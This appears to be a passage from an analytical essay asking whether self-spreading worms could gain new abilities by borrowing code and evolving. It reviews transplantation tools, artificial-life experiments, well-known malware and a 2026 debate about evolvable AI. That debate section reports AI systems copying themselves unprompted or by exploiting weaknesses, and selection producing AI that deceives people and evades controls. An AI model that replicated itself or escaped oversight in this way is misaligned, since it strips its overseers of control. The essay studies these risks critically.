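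This is a good answer for the borrowed functions, but it moves the difficulty into $EF$, which the model represents by a single symbol. *Automated Software Transplantation* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) describes µScalpel, a research tool that moves functions between ordinary programs. The tool has about 28,000 lines of code and also relies on other software to analyse the programs, which gives some idea of what $EF$ would involve.

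That is enormous compared with the viruses of Spafford's time, but it is far smaller than an operating system and would fill only a tiny part of a modern disk. So size alone is no longer a strong objection. The bigger problem is that people still have to make several of the hardest decisions when using µScalpel.

### Viruses that merged with other programs

A virus that infects a program does not normally gain that program's abilities. Spafford explains that most viruses add their code to the host program and leave the host's own code almost unchanged. Some instead wrap themselves around the host, which becomes a subroutine of the virus. If the host is a spreadsheet program, the virus then formally contains an entire spreadsheet program. But it only runs that program as the user intended, and it copies only its own code when it spreads.

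Malicious programs have sometimes merged in ways that lasted longer. *Virus infects worm by mistake* (Botezatu, 2012), written for the security company Bitdefender, explains that a virus infecting the programs on a computer may also infect a worm that is already there. When the worm spreads, it carries the virus with it. Bitdefender found 40,000 such combinations in a sample of 10 million files, or 0.4%.

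One pair consisted of the worm Rimecud and the virus Virtob. Rimecud spread through file-sharing programs, USB drives and chat messages, and stole passwords. Virtob infected program files and web pages. Each also accepted commands from a remote attacker. Together they had more ways to spread and could run both sets of commands, and if security software removed one, the other might survive. Rimecud also carried Virtob to other computers, which can matter a lot to a virus that has no good way of reaching them itself.

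However, the combination could do nothing that one of the two programs could not already do. Rimecud did not use Virtob's code to choose which passwords to steal, and Virtob did not use the stolen passwords. *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012) noted that Bitdefender had no evidence that the combination did more damage than the two programs would do separately on the same computer, though the company thought it plausible that the combination spread more easily.

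The best evidence for premise 1 comes from macro viruses. A macro is a small program stored in a document, usually to automate a task in a word processor. *Mushy Mutating Macros*, by the antivirus researcher Dave Chess, describes a virus called DZT that consisted of two macros, either of which could spread alone. DZT copied its macros by name. If one was missing and the computer had an unrelated macro with the same name, DZT would copy that macro instead and carry it to other computers. Antivirus researchers called this "snatching". Some variants of another virus, Showoff, carried a macro that came from a third virus, Rapi.

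Snatching fully satisfies premise 1, since the DZT virus took a function from another program, kept it and passed it on to its copies. It could do this because the word processor's designers had made macros interchangeable. Macros are separate, named units in a common language, and the same word processor runs all of them. But DZT chose the macro by its name, so the macro would be useful to the virus only by luck.

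Chess describes a hypothetical virus that displays a silly message every March, which prompts people to remove it. On one computer, an ordinary macro happens to overwrite the macro that displays the message. The new version would probably spread better because nobody would notice it. This would be a simple case of natural selection, but the virus would benefit from losing a function, and almost any macro without a visible effect would have worked as well in its place. Chess expected accidental changes to produce many more variants, but expected that people would still write the most significant new viruses.

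### What µScalpel needed from people

µScalpel is a much better test of premise 2, because its purpose is to make borrowed functions work in their new program. Barr and colleagues call the function an "organ", the program it comes from the donor and the program that receives it the host. Before the tool could start, people had to supply:

- the donor, and the place in its code where the function begins
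- the host, and the place where the function should go
- tests of what the function should do
- tests of what the host should still be able to do afterwards
- a way to adapt the donor's test inputs to the host and to decide when two outputs count as the same

µScalpel first collects every piece of code that the function might call, directly or through other functions. It also traces a path back to the start of the donor, because code along that path may prepare data that the function needs. The result is deliberately too large.

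It then evolves a smaller version. Each candidate starts with one line of the collected code and a random pairing between the function's variables and variables of the same type in the host. The tool combines and alters candidates over many generations. A candidate that does not compile, meaning that the computer cannot translate it into a runnable program, scores zero. The others get a score between one third and 1:

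$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{T_X}{T} + \frac{T_P}{T}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tests, $T_X$ the number that finish without a crash and $T_P$ the number the candidate passes. With five tests, a candidate that finished four and passed two would score about 0.73. The search uses this partial credit to detect whether it is getting closer, and µScalpel computes it from tests that people wrote.

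Barr and colleagues tried to move functions from five donor programs into three hosts, and ran each of the 15 combinations 20 times. The functions included archiving files, encrypting them and running a web server. The hosts were Pidgin, a chat program; SOX, an audio processor; and Cflow, which maps how the parts of a C program call one another. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least some runs passed every test. Of the 300 runs, 188 (63%) passed every test. One of the successful combinations was a check that put Cflow's function back into Cflow. Without it, the figures are 11 of 14 combinations and 60% of runs.

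The three failures all involved the web server. Its code contains a loop that waits for network requests, so some of the hosts' tests never finished. In Pidgin, all 20 runs passed the tests that Pidgin's developers had written, but those tests exercised only 8% of the program and never ran the new code. When the researchers added fuller tests, all 20 runs failed.

An average run took between 3 and 89 minutes, depending on the combination. The researchers also moved a video encoder into the media player VLC after removing its existing one. This took 26 hours of computing, excluding the work of choosing the code and preparing the tests. They estimated from VLC's history that human programmers had needed an average of 20 days to update the same feature, though that is elapsed time, not hours of work. In a follow-up, *Automated Transplantation of Call Graph and Layout Features into Kate* (2015),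 Marginean, Barr and colleagues moved two features into a text editor, and 34 of 40 runs passed every test.

These results show that software can do much of the integration automatically. They support the claim about worms less than they seem to, because a spreading program would have no one to mark the code or write the tests.

### Why borrowed functions fail

*Reusing Battle-tested Code* (Songpetchmongkol, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 approaches to moving code automatically. Of these, 24 needed someone to point to the code or describe what to look for. Two of the other three generated new code from scratch, using goals defined by people, and the third drew on a bank of code prepared by its developers. Adapting the code was the most automated step. But 13 approaches relied on an outside method to check the results, and for eight of those, people did this by hand.

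The first obstacle is finding where a function begins and ends. In source code, the text that programmers write, a function has a name and a clear beginning, but the code it relies on may be spread across many files. The video encoder that µScalpel moved into VLC came to 23,000 lines, about half of them declarations of variables shared between functions. Most of the software on an ordinary computer is compiled, and compiled code usually lacks the programmers' comments and many of their names. µScalpel works only on C source code, so it couldn't take functions from compiled software.

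Code also depends on other code, and on conditions that nobody wrote down. Songpetchmongkol and colleagues describe a tool by Reid and colleagues that retrieved 6,954 snippets of code from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Only 327 of them, under 5%, compiled unchanged. Simple automatic repairs raised this to 2,037, or 29%, although a snippet can compile and still do the wrong thing. Other dependencies are discovered only after the code has been successfully moved. When Barr and colleagues put an audio function into Pidgin, they discovered that it could not handle an empty list, because the donor program had never given it one.

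Data formats can cause just as much trouble, and a mismatch may not produce an error. In one of Barr and colleagues' examples, the borrowed function needs the length of a list, which is a whole number. The host has several whole-number variables, including the list's length and a position in the list. All have the right type, but only the length gives correct results, and µScalpel needs a test to identify it. Sometimes no available variable is suitable. CodeCarbonCopy, a tool by Sidiroglou-Douskos and colleagues, completed seven of eight transfers and failed at the eighth because it could not convert data between the two programs.

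Even when a transplanted function runs correctly, it may not do what was intended, because µScalpel relies entirely on its tests to determine what the function is for. The researchers had tested the video encoder on lossless compression, which keeps every detail, so µScalpel extracted the lossless part. VLC normally uses lossy compression, which discards some detail to save space. The transplanted encoder passed all its tests but produced files up to 1.7 times as large as VLC's usual ones.

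Another tool in the review records what a piece of code does with various inputs, then looks for code elsewhere that does the same, so it needs no written tests. In one case it replaced a sorting routine with a quicker one from another program. This works because the old routine defines what the new one should do. A worm trying to gain a new ability has no old routine to compare with, and Songpetchmongkol and colleagues point out that the tool's developers do not explain how to find code for a function that the program lacks.

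The last obstacle is deciding when to call the function. µScalpel puts it at a place a person has chosen, and it runs whenever the program reaches that place. Pidgin, a chat program, has no use for a map of C code, so when Barr and colleagues moved the function that draws one into it, they also added a window where the user chooses which files to analyse. The user decided when the function was needed and what to give it, but a worm would have to decide both itself.

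A worm could get around some of these obstacles by calling functions instead of copying them, an option included in the model of Iliopoulos and colleagues. An operating system's functions have fixed names and documented formats, and their dependencies are already on the machine. A worm that stored the right calls could use the same functions on every machine with that operating system. This is probably the strongest form of premise 1, but it only gives the worm access to functions that every other program on the machine can call.

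### Tools that use language models

Language models make it much easier to determine what code is meant to do, because they can often infer this from the code and its surroundings. Two tools in the review by Songpetchmongkol and colleagues show how trained models have changed this work.

AdaptivePaste, by Liu and colleagues, adapts Python code that a programmer has pasted into a new place. Its neural network predicts which variables in the surrounding program the pasted code should use. This helps distinguish a list's length from a position in the list, but the programmer still chooses the code and where to paste it.

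LLMigrate, by Beyzaei and colleagues, moves tests between Android apps that do similar jobs, such as two shopping apps. A language model turns each test into a description of what the user is trying to do, then picks the buttons on the other app's screens that would achieve it. It can also fill in a required field that the first app did not have. LLMigrate successfully transferred 97.5% of tests in its main evaluation, and 93% on 15 apps of kinds that the model was less likely to have seen in training. CraftDroid, an older tool that matched buttons by their labels and other properties, transferred 74.5% in its own evaluation.

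LLMigrate moves tests, not features, and people checked its results by hand. Still, it matches two programs by what their parts are for, which was very hard to do with older tools. Songpetchmongkol and colleagues caution that code written by language models can contain subtle errors, and they call the models unproven for large, robust features. That judgement may soon be out of date. They also suggest using language models to find code worth moving and to write the missing tests, both of which people still mostly do themselves.

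If such tools keep improving, premise 2 may become true of programs that contain a capable language model. But in such a worm, an AI that people had trained would do the integration.

### Fifty additions at 90% each

Suppose a worm adds functions one at a time, and each addition has a 90% chance of leaving it working. The chance that it still works is about 35% (0.9^10) after ten additions and about 0.5% (0.9^50) after fifty.

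The calculation assumes that each addition carries the same risk, that the risks are independent, that any failure disables the whole worm, and that nothing detects or repairs a failure. The 90% figure is only an illustration, but it is not too pessimistic. In Barr and colleagues' experiments, the host still passed the fuller tests of its old functions in only 196 of 300 runs (65%), even though people had chosen where the new code went. At 65% per addition, a program would have about a 1% chance of surviving ten additions.

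If the worm instead kept a working copy of itself, tested each addition and discarded the ones that failed, it would need about 56 attempts to make 50 successful additions, provided the test was perfect. The table shows the chance that the worm still works when the test misses some failures but never rejects a good addition.

| Functions added | No testing | Test catches 90% of failures | Test catches 99% of failures |
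|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 58% | 95% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.002% | 33% |

A test that catches 90% of failures is very useful for a worm with fifty extra functions but nearly useless for one with a thousand. Even professional tests can do much worse than 90%. Pidgin's own tests, for example, missed the web server's fault in all 20 runs.

The functions are also unlikely to be independent, since two that work separately may still interfere with each other, for example by changing the same file. Fifty functions form 1,225 pairs. If each pair had a 0.1% chance of a fatal conflict, the worm would have only a 29% chance of avoiding all of them, even if every function worked perfectly alone. The worm could reduce this risk by running each function separately, so that a crash in one did not affect the rest, but functions that never exchange data cannot combine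 to solve a problem.

A better reply in defense of the claim is that a worm exists in many copies. If a million copies each made fifty untested additions, each with a 90% chance of working, about 5,000 copies would still work, and they could quickly replace the ones that had failed. Survival would test the additions, so nobody would need to write a test. The reliability calculation therefore does not refute the claim by itself.

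But a copy survives as long as it can still spread, even if its borrowed functions produce nonsense or never run. Iliopoulos and colleagues expected borrowed code to be beneficial only very rarely. Suppose one attempted addition in a hundred is useful, and the useful ones never break the worm. A surviving copy with fifty additions would then have, on average, about 0.6 useful functions and 49.4 that are useless but don't stop it from spreading. For the share of useful functions to rise, they would have to help the worm spread, so that copies with more of them outnumbered the rest.

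## What mutation and selection can build in programs that copy themselves

Natural selection is the best available answer to the problem of integration because it fits parts together without a designer. Animals with slightly better eyes left more offspring, and over a very long time the parts came to work well together, though nobody tested the eye or worked out how to connect it to the brain. If a worm's copies varied and competed in the same way, selection might fit its borrowed functions together, as programmers do in ordinary software.

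### Three conditions for evolution

Iliopoulos and colleagues name three things that evolution requires:

- copying, so that offspring resemble their parents
- heritable variation, meaning differences between copies that the copies pass on
- differences in reproductive success that result from this variation

Self-spreading programs copy themselves, but their heritable variation is much weaker, since copies of a virus mostly differ only in how their code looks. Selection can act on these differences, because a copy whose disguise fools a scanner will outlast one whose disguise fails, but this would not give the virus a new function. Iliopoulos and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that existing viruses show no differences in reproductive success, on the grounds that copies that behave alike should do equally well.

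Accidents have occasionally produced larger differences. A bug in Microsoft Word once corrupted macro viruses and created thousands of variants. Many could still spread because their error handling let Word ignore the damage, and one intact command was enough to copy them. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe several accidents of this kind, but the variants' advantage was usually that security software no longer recognised them.

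### Why random changes break ordinary programs

Evolvability is how readily random changes to a self-copying program produce working variants, some of them better. It differs greatly between programming languages. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that programs in x86, the machine instructions most desktop and laptop computers have long used, tolerate mutations in only fractions of a percent of their code. In the languages that artificial-life researchers design for evolution experiments, several percent to tens of percent of mutations leave the program working.

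Part of the reason is how instructions are encoded and how they refer to one another. x86 instructions vary in length, so changing one byte can make the processor misread the instructions after it. A jump to another part of the program usually specifies an exact distance, which becomes wrong if anything in between grows or shrinks. In Tierra, an artificial-life system from the early 1990s, a jump goes to the nearest matching pattern of instructions, so it often still works after the surrounding code has moved.

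Suppose 0.5% of random changes leave an x86 program working, compared with 30% in an artificial-life language. If the changes are independent, one x86 copy in 8 million would still work after three of them, compared with one in 37 in the artificial-life language. Selection helps, because working copies can multiply after each change. But Iliopoulos and colleagues say that evolution works best when 10% to 40% of mutations are neutral, or neither helpful nor harmful. Neutral changes accumulate in a lineage and may eventually bring it within one step of a useful change that its ancestors could not have reached.

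The figure for x86 depends on what counts as a mutation. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2014), Eric Schulte and colleagues deleted, copied and swapped whole instructions or statements in ordinary programs. The programs still passed their tests after more than 30% of these changes. Some of the altered programs probably had faults that the tests missed, but the result suggests that ordinary software is much less likely to break when mutations change larger units of code.

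This supports the plan of Iliopoulos and colleagues to have malware borrow whole functions. They expected such borrowing to be neutral far more often than random changes to machine code. Brittleness is therefore a strong objection to the idea that a worm could evolve through copying errors, but a weaker one if the worm adopts complete functions.

### Tierra's shrinking parasites

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra to see how programs would evolve if nobody gave them a task. He wrote a self-copying program 80 instructions long and put it in the memory of a simulated computer. Its descendants mutated and competed for processor time and memory (*Self-replication and Computational Universality*, 2025). When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest.

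Parasites only 45 instructions long soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying and used the copying code of longer programs nearby. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved that captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. When Ray gave every program the same amount of processor time regardless of its length, programs kept getting shorter. One with 22 instructions could still copy itself without help.

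The programs in Tierra evolved a growing variety of ways to reproduce, but they did not go on to gain skills unrelated to reproduction. Ray did not reward particular behaviour, but he did decide how the system divided processor time among programs, which determined whether short programs had an advantage.

The parasites pose a problem for the claim about worms. They used a function from another program, which is close to what premise 1 requires, but they benefited because this let them carry less code of their own. A program gains little by carrying a function it can call on any machine. Under similar selection pressure, a worm would keep access to the functions that helped it spread and lose most of the others.

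### Avida's rewards for logic

Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, provides the best evidence that selection can integrate functions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), by Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami, describes an experiment in which self-copying programs could also perform nine logical operations on numbers. A program that performed one correctly received extra processor time, so it could reproduce faster. The hardest, EQU, reports the positions at which two binary numbers have the same digit. It earned the largest reward, making a program run 32 times as fast.

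EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The programs that performed it descended from programs that performed simpler operations, and they reused some of the code for those operations. The researchers rewarded only EQU in another 50 populations, and it did not evolve in any of them.

Iliopoulos and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that complex functions can evolve within days, as long as mutations can produce the simpler functions they depend on. This supports premise 2, because no programmer combined the simpler functions. But the researchers chose the nine operations and rewarded each one, including easy operations that harder ones could build on. The list also ended with EQU, so a program that could already perform all nine operations got no reward for evolving harder logic.

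A worm on the Internet doesn't get extra copies for doing logic correctly. If the early parts of a general problem-solver would not help it spread, the worm is like the 50 populations in which EQU never evolved. To evolve general intelligence, it would need a path from simple functions on which nearly every step helps it spread, or at least does it no harm, and no one has described such a path.

### Self-copying programs from random code

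Ray wrote the first self-copying program in Tierra, and Avida also started with a hand-written one. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues showed in *Computational Life* (2024) that such programs can arise without a designer. They filled simulated environments with random programs, none of which could copy itself, and set no measure of success. Self-copying programs tended to appear anyway, even without background mutation, because the programs altered themselves and one another when they interacted.

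The main experiment used 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long. The computer joined random pairs of programs, ran the combined code and then separated the halves. The code could overwrite either half, so a program that happened to copy itself over its partner could spread quickly. Self-copiers took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of runs. They never appeared in one minimal language, perhaps because the shortest known self-copier in that language is fairly long.

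A self-copying program can arise by chance because copying itself takes very little code. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* notes that the computer scientist John Koza had also found self-copying programs by random search, in the language Lisp. A program that could plan or learn would need much more code, so these results do not suggest that one could also arise by chance.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that increasingly complex dynamics kept emerging after self-copying programs arose. But programs fixed at 64 bytes could not accumulate functions, and the complexity was in how they copied and overwrote each other. Nobody rewarded them for solving problems. People also supplied the programming language, and *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the interpreter, the software that carries out the programs' instructions,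 never changed.

### Making the parts of a worm cooperate

Simulations of evolution tend to level off after a while. In *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, Turney (2018) argues that copying, variation and selection are enough only for a limited kind of evolution. To keep producing new solutions, he argues, evolution also needs ways for things to join and split apart, and some mechanism that makes the parts of a whole cooperate, sacrificing some of their own reproductive success for the success of the whole.

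One of Turney's examples is the mitochondrion, which provides energy in the cells of animals and plants. Its ancestors were free-living single-celled organisms that came to live inside other cells. Some of their genes later moved into the host's genome, which tied the mitochondrion to its host. He also discusses genes that became linked in chromosomes. Two linked genes take longer to copy than either does alone, so the link is a disadvantage unless the cell needs both.

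A worm that takes in code from another program goes through something like this joining. But when the virus Virtob infected the worm Rimecud, nothing enforced cooperation between them. Virtob could still infect other files on its own, so a change that helped Virtob but harmed Rimecud might well have spread. To evolve as a unit, the two would have had to succeed or fail together for many generations. Borrowed functions that cannot copy themselves avoid this conflict, but each one, like a linked gene, makes the worm slower to copy, so it has to help the worm enough to outweigh the delay.

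Turney describes the conditions under which major changes are possible, but deliberately leaves aside how likely they are. He tested these conditions against past transitions, such as the origins of multicellular life and human language, but did not build a simulation that meets them. They plausibly explain why simulated evolution stalls, but nobody can yet use them to predict how far a worm would evolve.

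### When cleverness would pay a worm

Selection favors code that helps a worm spread, whether or not it makes the worm more intelligent. Suppose an added function makes a worm 1% less successful at reproducing in each generation and has no benefit. If the versions with and without the function start in equal numbers, the version without it outnumbers the other by about 150 to 1 after 500 generations. If the function also has a benefit that raises reproductive success by 2%, the version with it wins by about 130 to 1. Very small effects on spreading can therefore decide which version survives. But a function that made the worm much better at diagnosing diseases, and no better at spreading, would disappear like any other code that doesn't help the worm spread.

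Intelligence would help most where machines differed so much that a fixed method failed on nearly all of them, or where defences changed faster than mutations could keep up. A worm in a well-defended company network might benefit greatly from being able to understand an unfamiliar system. But if millions of machines have the same unrepaired flaw, a short program that exploits it quickly would probably beat one that spends time reasoning, because the shorter program would be quicker to copy and harder to notice.

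Defenders could push worms towards greater ability by blocking simple ones. In *Evolution and Complexity*, Miconi (2008) discusses this kind of arms race as one of the reasons people give for expecting evolution to favour complexity. He accepts that the most complex living things have become more complex over time, but thinks the trend is passive. Life began near the minimum possible complexity, so even if changes have no overall direction, the most complex lineages will move further from the starting point. In his view, lineages can gain an advantage by becoming simpler just as readily as by becoming more complex. Darwin made a similar point when he asked how an intestinal worm would benefit from being highly organised.

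The human mind evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so selection for reproduction can produce general intelligence. Our own case doesn't show how often this happens, because every intelligent species would find that intelligence had evolved on its planet, even if it evolved on only a tiny fraction of planets with life. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, cites the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom on this point.

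Iliopoulos and colleagues respond to doubts that evolution would have enough time by pointing out that programs reproduce much faster than animals. In one long experiment, a strain of *E. coli* bacteria evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, and they think a computer virus could go through that many generations within weeks. To do so in three weeks, the virus would need to produce a new generation about every 58 seconds.

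Copying can be that quick, but a worm that doubled every 58 seconds would reach 8 billion copies in 33 generations, or about half an hour, and then run out of new machines. After that, new copies would have to replace old ones or reinfect machines that their owners had cleaned, which could be much slower. Copies competing inside the same machines, as in Tierra, could keep reproducing quickly. But selection would then favor copies that beat other copies of the worm, which may not require any understanding of the outside world.

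### Why programmers do not evolve software

Researchers have spent decades trying to evolve useful programs. In genetic programming, the best-known method, a computer generates many programs, scores them on a task, and combines and mutates the best ones to make the next generation. The researchers can choose a programming language that tolerates mutations, reward partial success and run the process for as long as their resources allow, so their programs have many advantages over a worm.

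Yampolskiy reviewed the results and concluded that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counts a program as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. Software evolved from scratch can't start from an existing version of the program, but it can call existing functions.

One of Yampolskiy's examples is a 2017 system called AI Programmer, which its developers described as generating complete programs. It took 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi", and that program included some meaningless extra characters. A program that printed "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations. The longer text has about eight times as many characters but took about 1,000 times as many generations. Yampolskiy admits that this is an extreme example, but he considers it representative of much of the field. He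 also quotes a 2009 review that found no evolved program with more than two loops nested one inside another.

He considers six explanations:

- The researchers programmed their experiments badly.
- Their algorithms represent evolution inaccurately.
- The simulated environments are too simple.
- Computers are too slow or have too little memory.
- Software is unsuited to evolution.
- The theory of evolution is wrong or incomplete.

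Yampolskiy mainly blames a lack of computing power, since his estimates of the work done by biological evolution far exceed what computers can do. But he also concludes that the space of working programs is very large and discrete, meaning that there may be no series of small improvements leading to the desired program, because a small error often makes a program useless. A worm that built a large enough botnet might overcome the lack of computing power, but more machines would help much less if working programs are too far apart for small changes to connect them.

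His reason for rejecting simple environments as an explanation is weak. He argues that the Internet is complex and already contains many self-modifying viruses. But those viruses mostly modify their appearance, so their failure to become more capable is little evidence of what functional evolution could achieve there.

He also points out that complex programs are hard to score automatically. Judging an operating system, for example, might require human users in every generation, which would be extremely slow. A worm has an automatic score, because each copy either spreads or fails to spread. But the ability to plan a delivery round would improve that score only if it helped the worm spread.

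Evolutionary search can be very good at adapting existing software when people prepare the problem well, as they did for µScalpel. Yampolskiy's conclusion is about creating new software without that help.

Since that 2018 analysis, researchers have used language models to propose changes to programs, which works much better than mutating them at random. This is consistent with Yampolskiy's view that a generally intelligent system might one day judge evolving programs well enough to make genetic programming succeed, so that evolved software would be a product of AI and not its cause. He also challenged other researchers to prove him wrong by evolving non-trivial software from scratch.

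### The 2026 dispute about evolvable AI

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The paper began a dispute over whether AI itself might soon evolve. The three researchers consider AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control.

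They argue that current work on AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, may soon produce systems that meet all the conditions for evolution. Such systems could evolve faster than living things because they could pass on abilities acquired during use and improve themselves by design, without waiting for random mutations. They would also compete with people for resources. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institution, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any system that copied itself efficiently would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive.

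None of this requires human-level intelligence. The statement gives the example of the rabies virus, which is very simple but manipulates the mammals it infects. The statement also suggests that general intelligence may be a less important milestone than the point at which AI becomes complex enough to evolve towards greater complexity. This weakens the claim about worms, because if selection can produce dangerous behaviour in simple programs, those programs can succeed without becoming intelligent.

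The authors do not expect human control of reproduction to be a dependable safeguard. Unless the control is perfect, it favours systems that can evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. They also think that selecting AI for cognitive ability could make it better at deceiving people and escaping, whereas selecting cattle for traits such as milk yield has not made them harder to control. They therefore want reproduction of AI systems to remain under complete, centralised human control.

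In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but denies that AI is close to it. He argues, as he had in an earlier paper with Simon Friederich, that present AI is domesticated, because companies and customers select systems for being helpful and obedient. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a language model to rewrite its own code, keeps or discards versions according to tests that its designers chose.

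Müller and colleagues objected that nobody has central control over models that anyone can download and modify. Boudry answers that breeding doesn't require central control, since countless farmers and dog owners shaped crops and dogs without a central plan. A criminal who adapts an AI for attacks is also selecting it for a human purpose. The result may be very harmful, but the harm comes from the criminal's intentions and not from natural selection.

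He also rejects the idea that greater ability brings a desire to escape. He notes that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. This is less reassuring than he suggests, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent may be able to run commands and open network connections. He is more convincing when he argues more generally that a drive for self-preservation has to come either from deliberate programming or from many generations of selection outside human control.

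Boudry expects that someone will eventually release self-copying AI, by accident or on purpose, and that it will be very hard to eliminate completely. But he thinks an arms race with defenders is more likely than a catastrophe. Computer viruses are his closest analogy, since attackers and defenders have competed for decades without either side winning permanently. The analogy is seriously flawed because human programmers produced nearly all the new functions in those viruses, so their history doesn't show what malware could do if its functions evolved.

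Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered Boudry on 2 July 2026 in *Reply to Boudry*. They first appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty should not delay action against serious or irreversible harm. They also argue that breeding is unsafe even while people control it, because developers judge complex systems mainly by their behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

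On how soon the danger might arrive, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which AI systems copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in computers. They acknowledge that this copying has not yet come about through evolution, but say that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. That inference is reasonable but limited, because the experiments bear on only one of the three conditions, copying. The experiments do not show that copies outside human control would differ in heritable ways and compete for many generations.

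In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that the precautionary principle can itself cause harm, for example when fear of nuclear power leads countries to burn more fossil fuel. He accepts that developers cannot see everything inside their systems, but points out that dog breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He also disputes the use of the word "deception" for language models. A moth's misleading wing pattern helps its genes spread, he argues, whereas deceiving a particular user has no effect on whether a language model is copied in the future. He admits that imitations of deception may still be worrying.

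Müller and colleagues would prohibit releasing self-copying AI into the wild, and so would Boudry. They disagree about whether current development is bringing AI close to reproducing outside human control. Müller and colleagues think it is, partly because selecting for ability weakens the control people still have. Boudry thinks that control remains strong and that selection under it mostly makes AI more docile.

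This is hard to settle because neither side specifies a measurement that would show how close AI is. Rana and Singh (2026) make this criticism of the original paper in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but say regulators need measurable thresholds to determine when a system is evolvable enough to require controls. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, not only the model's capabilities.

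The dispute is about AI systems that would already be quite capable before they began to evolve outside human control. Ordinary worms often copy themselves beyond their authors' control, but their functions rarely change unless a programmer changes them.

In an article in Stuff, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks describes a suggestion by Müller and colleagues for combining free copying with rapid change. A language model could predict which functions it needed to survive and copy itself, then find code for them and incorporate it. It would not have to wait for a lucky mutation, though a trained model would again be integrating the code.

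## How capable malicious programs have become

Most malware contains no trained model, so it can't work out what another program's code does and fit that code into its own. Its history is therefore a fair test of how self-spreading programs change through copying, accident and selection alone. If worms tended to pick up functions from other programs as they spread, some should have shown signs of it by now.

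The table compares seven well-studied programs, dated by the year they became public. Many of the sizes and infection counts are rough estimates.

| Program | Size | What it could do besides spread | How far it spread | Who supplied its functions | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | A starter program of about 100 lines and a much larger main program | Hide its activity | Thousands of machines | Robert Morris, before release | Fixes that administrators shared within a day |
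| SQL Slammer (2003) | 376 bytes | Nothing | At least 75,000 machines | An unknown author, partly from published code | Congestion, then filters and repairs |
| Conficker (2008) | Around 100 kilobytes, depending on version | Block security software, download other programs | Millions of machines | Its authors, over several versions | Windows repairs and a coalition that blocked its control channels |
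| Stuxnet (2010) | About 500 kilobytes | Sabotage particular industrial equipment and conceal the damage | About 100,000 machines | A professional team, probably American and Israeli | A very narrow target, a built-in end date and repairs |
| Flame (2012) | Up to 20 megabytes | Record sound, screens and typing, and collect files | About 1,000 machines | Its operators, who could send new parts | Discovery, after which the operators removed it |
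| Mirai (2016) | Around 100 kilobytes, depending on the device | Flood targets with traffic, remove rival malware | 600,000 devices at its peak | Its authors, then competing operators | Router repairs and action by network operators |
| Shai-Hulud, the npm worm (2025) | Over 3 megabytes | Steal and publish passwords and access keys | About 200 to 500 software packages, depending on the count | Its unknown authors | Removal of infected packages and a block on new ones |

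### Size and spread

Slammer is the smallest program in the table and one of the fastest worms ever released. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Flame is about 53,000 times as large, but Kaspersky, the Russian security company that helped discover it, thought it had infected only about 1,000 machines.

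Flame's operators decided where it should spread and wanted it to stay secret, so that comparison is not a fair test of whether size slows a program's spread. Counts from different decades are also hard to compare. The few thousand machines the Morris worm infected in 1988 were a much larger share of the Internet than the 75,000 Slammer infected in 2003.

Code Red, a worm from 2001, is a better comparison because it also searched for victims at random without an operator. It was about ten times Slammer's size. The number of infected machines doubled every 37 minutes and passed 359,000 within a day. Slammer spread roughly a hundred times faster but probably infected fewer machines. Its small size helped it spread quickly, but the number of machines with the right flaw limited how far it could spread. Neither worm would have found more of these machines if it had been able to do more after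 infecting one.

Mirai infected devices such as home routers, security cameras and video recorders, which use several kinds of processor. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues partly attribute Mirai's success to its creators' insight that simple behaviour would let it run on many kinds of device. It infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours.

These cases fit the earlier argument that selection often favours short programs, but large worms can also spread. The npm worm's main file was typically over 3 megabytes, according to the security company Fluid Attacks. A file that size is quick to send over a modern connection.

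### Slammer's uncorrected mistakes

Slammer's author made several errors in the code that chose addresses at random, so each copy could reach only some of the Internet's addresses, however long it ran. Different copies covered different sets of addresses, and together they still found nearly every vulnerable machine.

Moore and colleagues thought Slammer's author had probably forgotten a step in writing a negative number and had also used two wrong instructions. A programmer could have corrected all three mistakes in minutes. At least 75,000 copies of Slammer ran, but none corrected any of the mistakes, because the copies were all identical and had no way to detect errors. Even in a population that large, selection could not fix the mistakes, because it requires differences between members.

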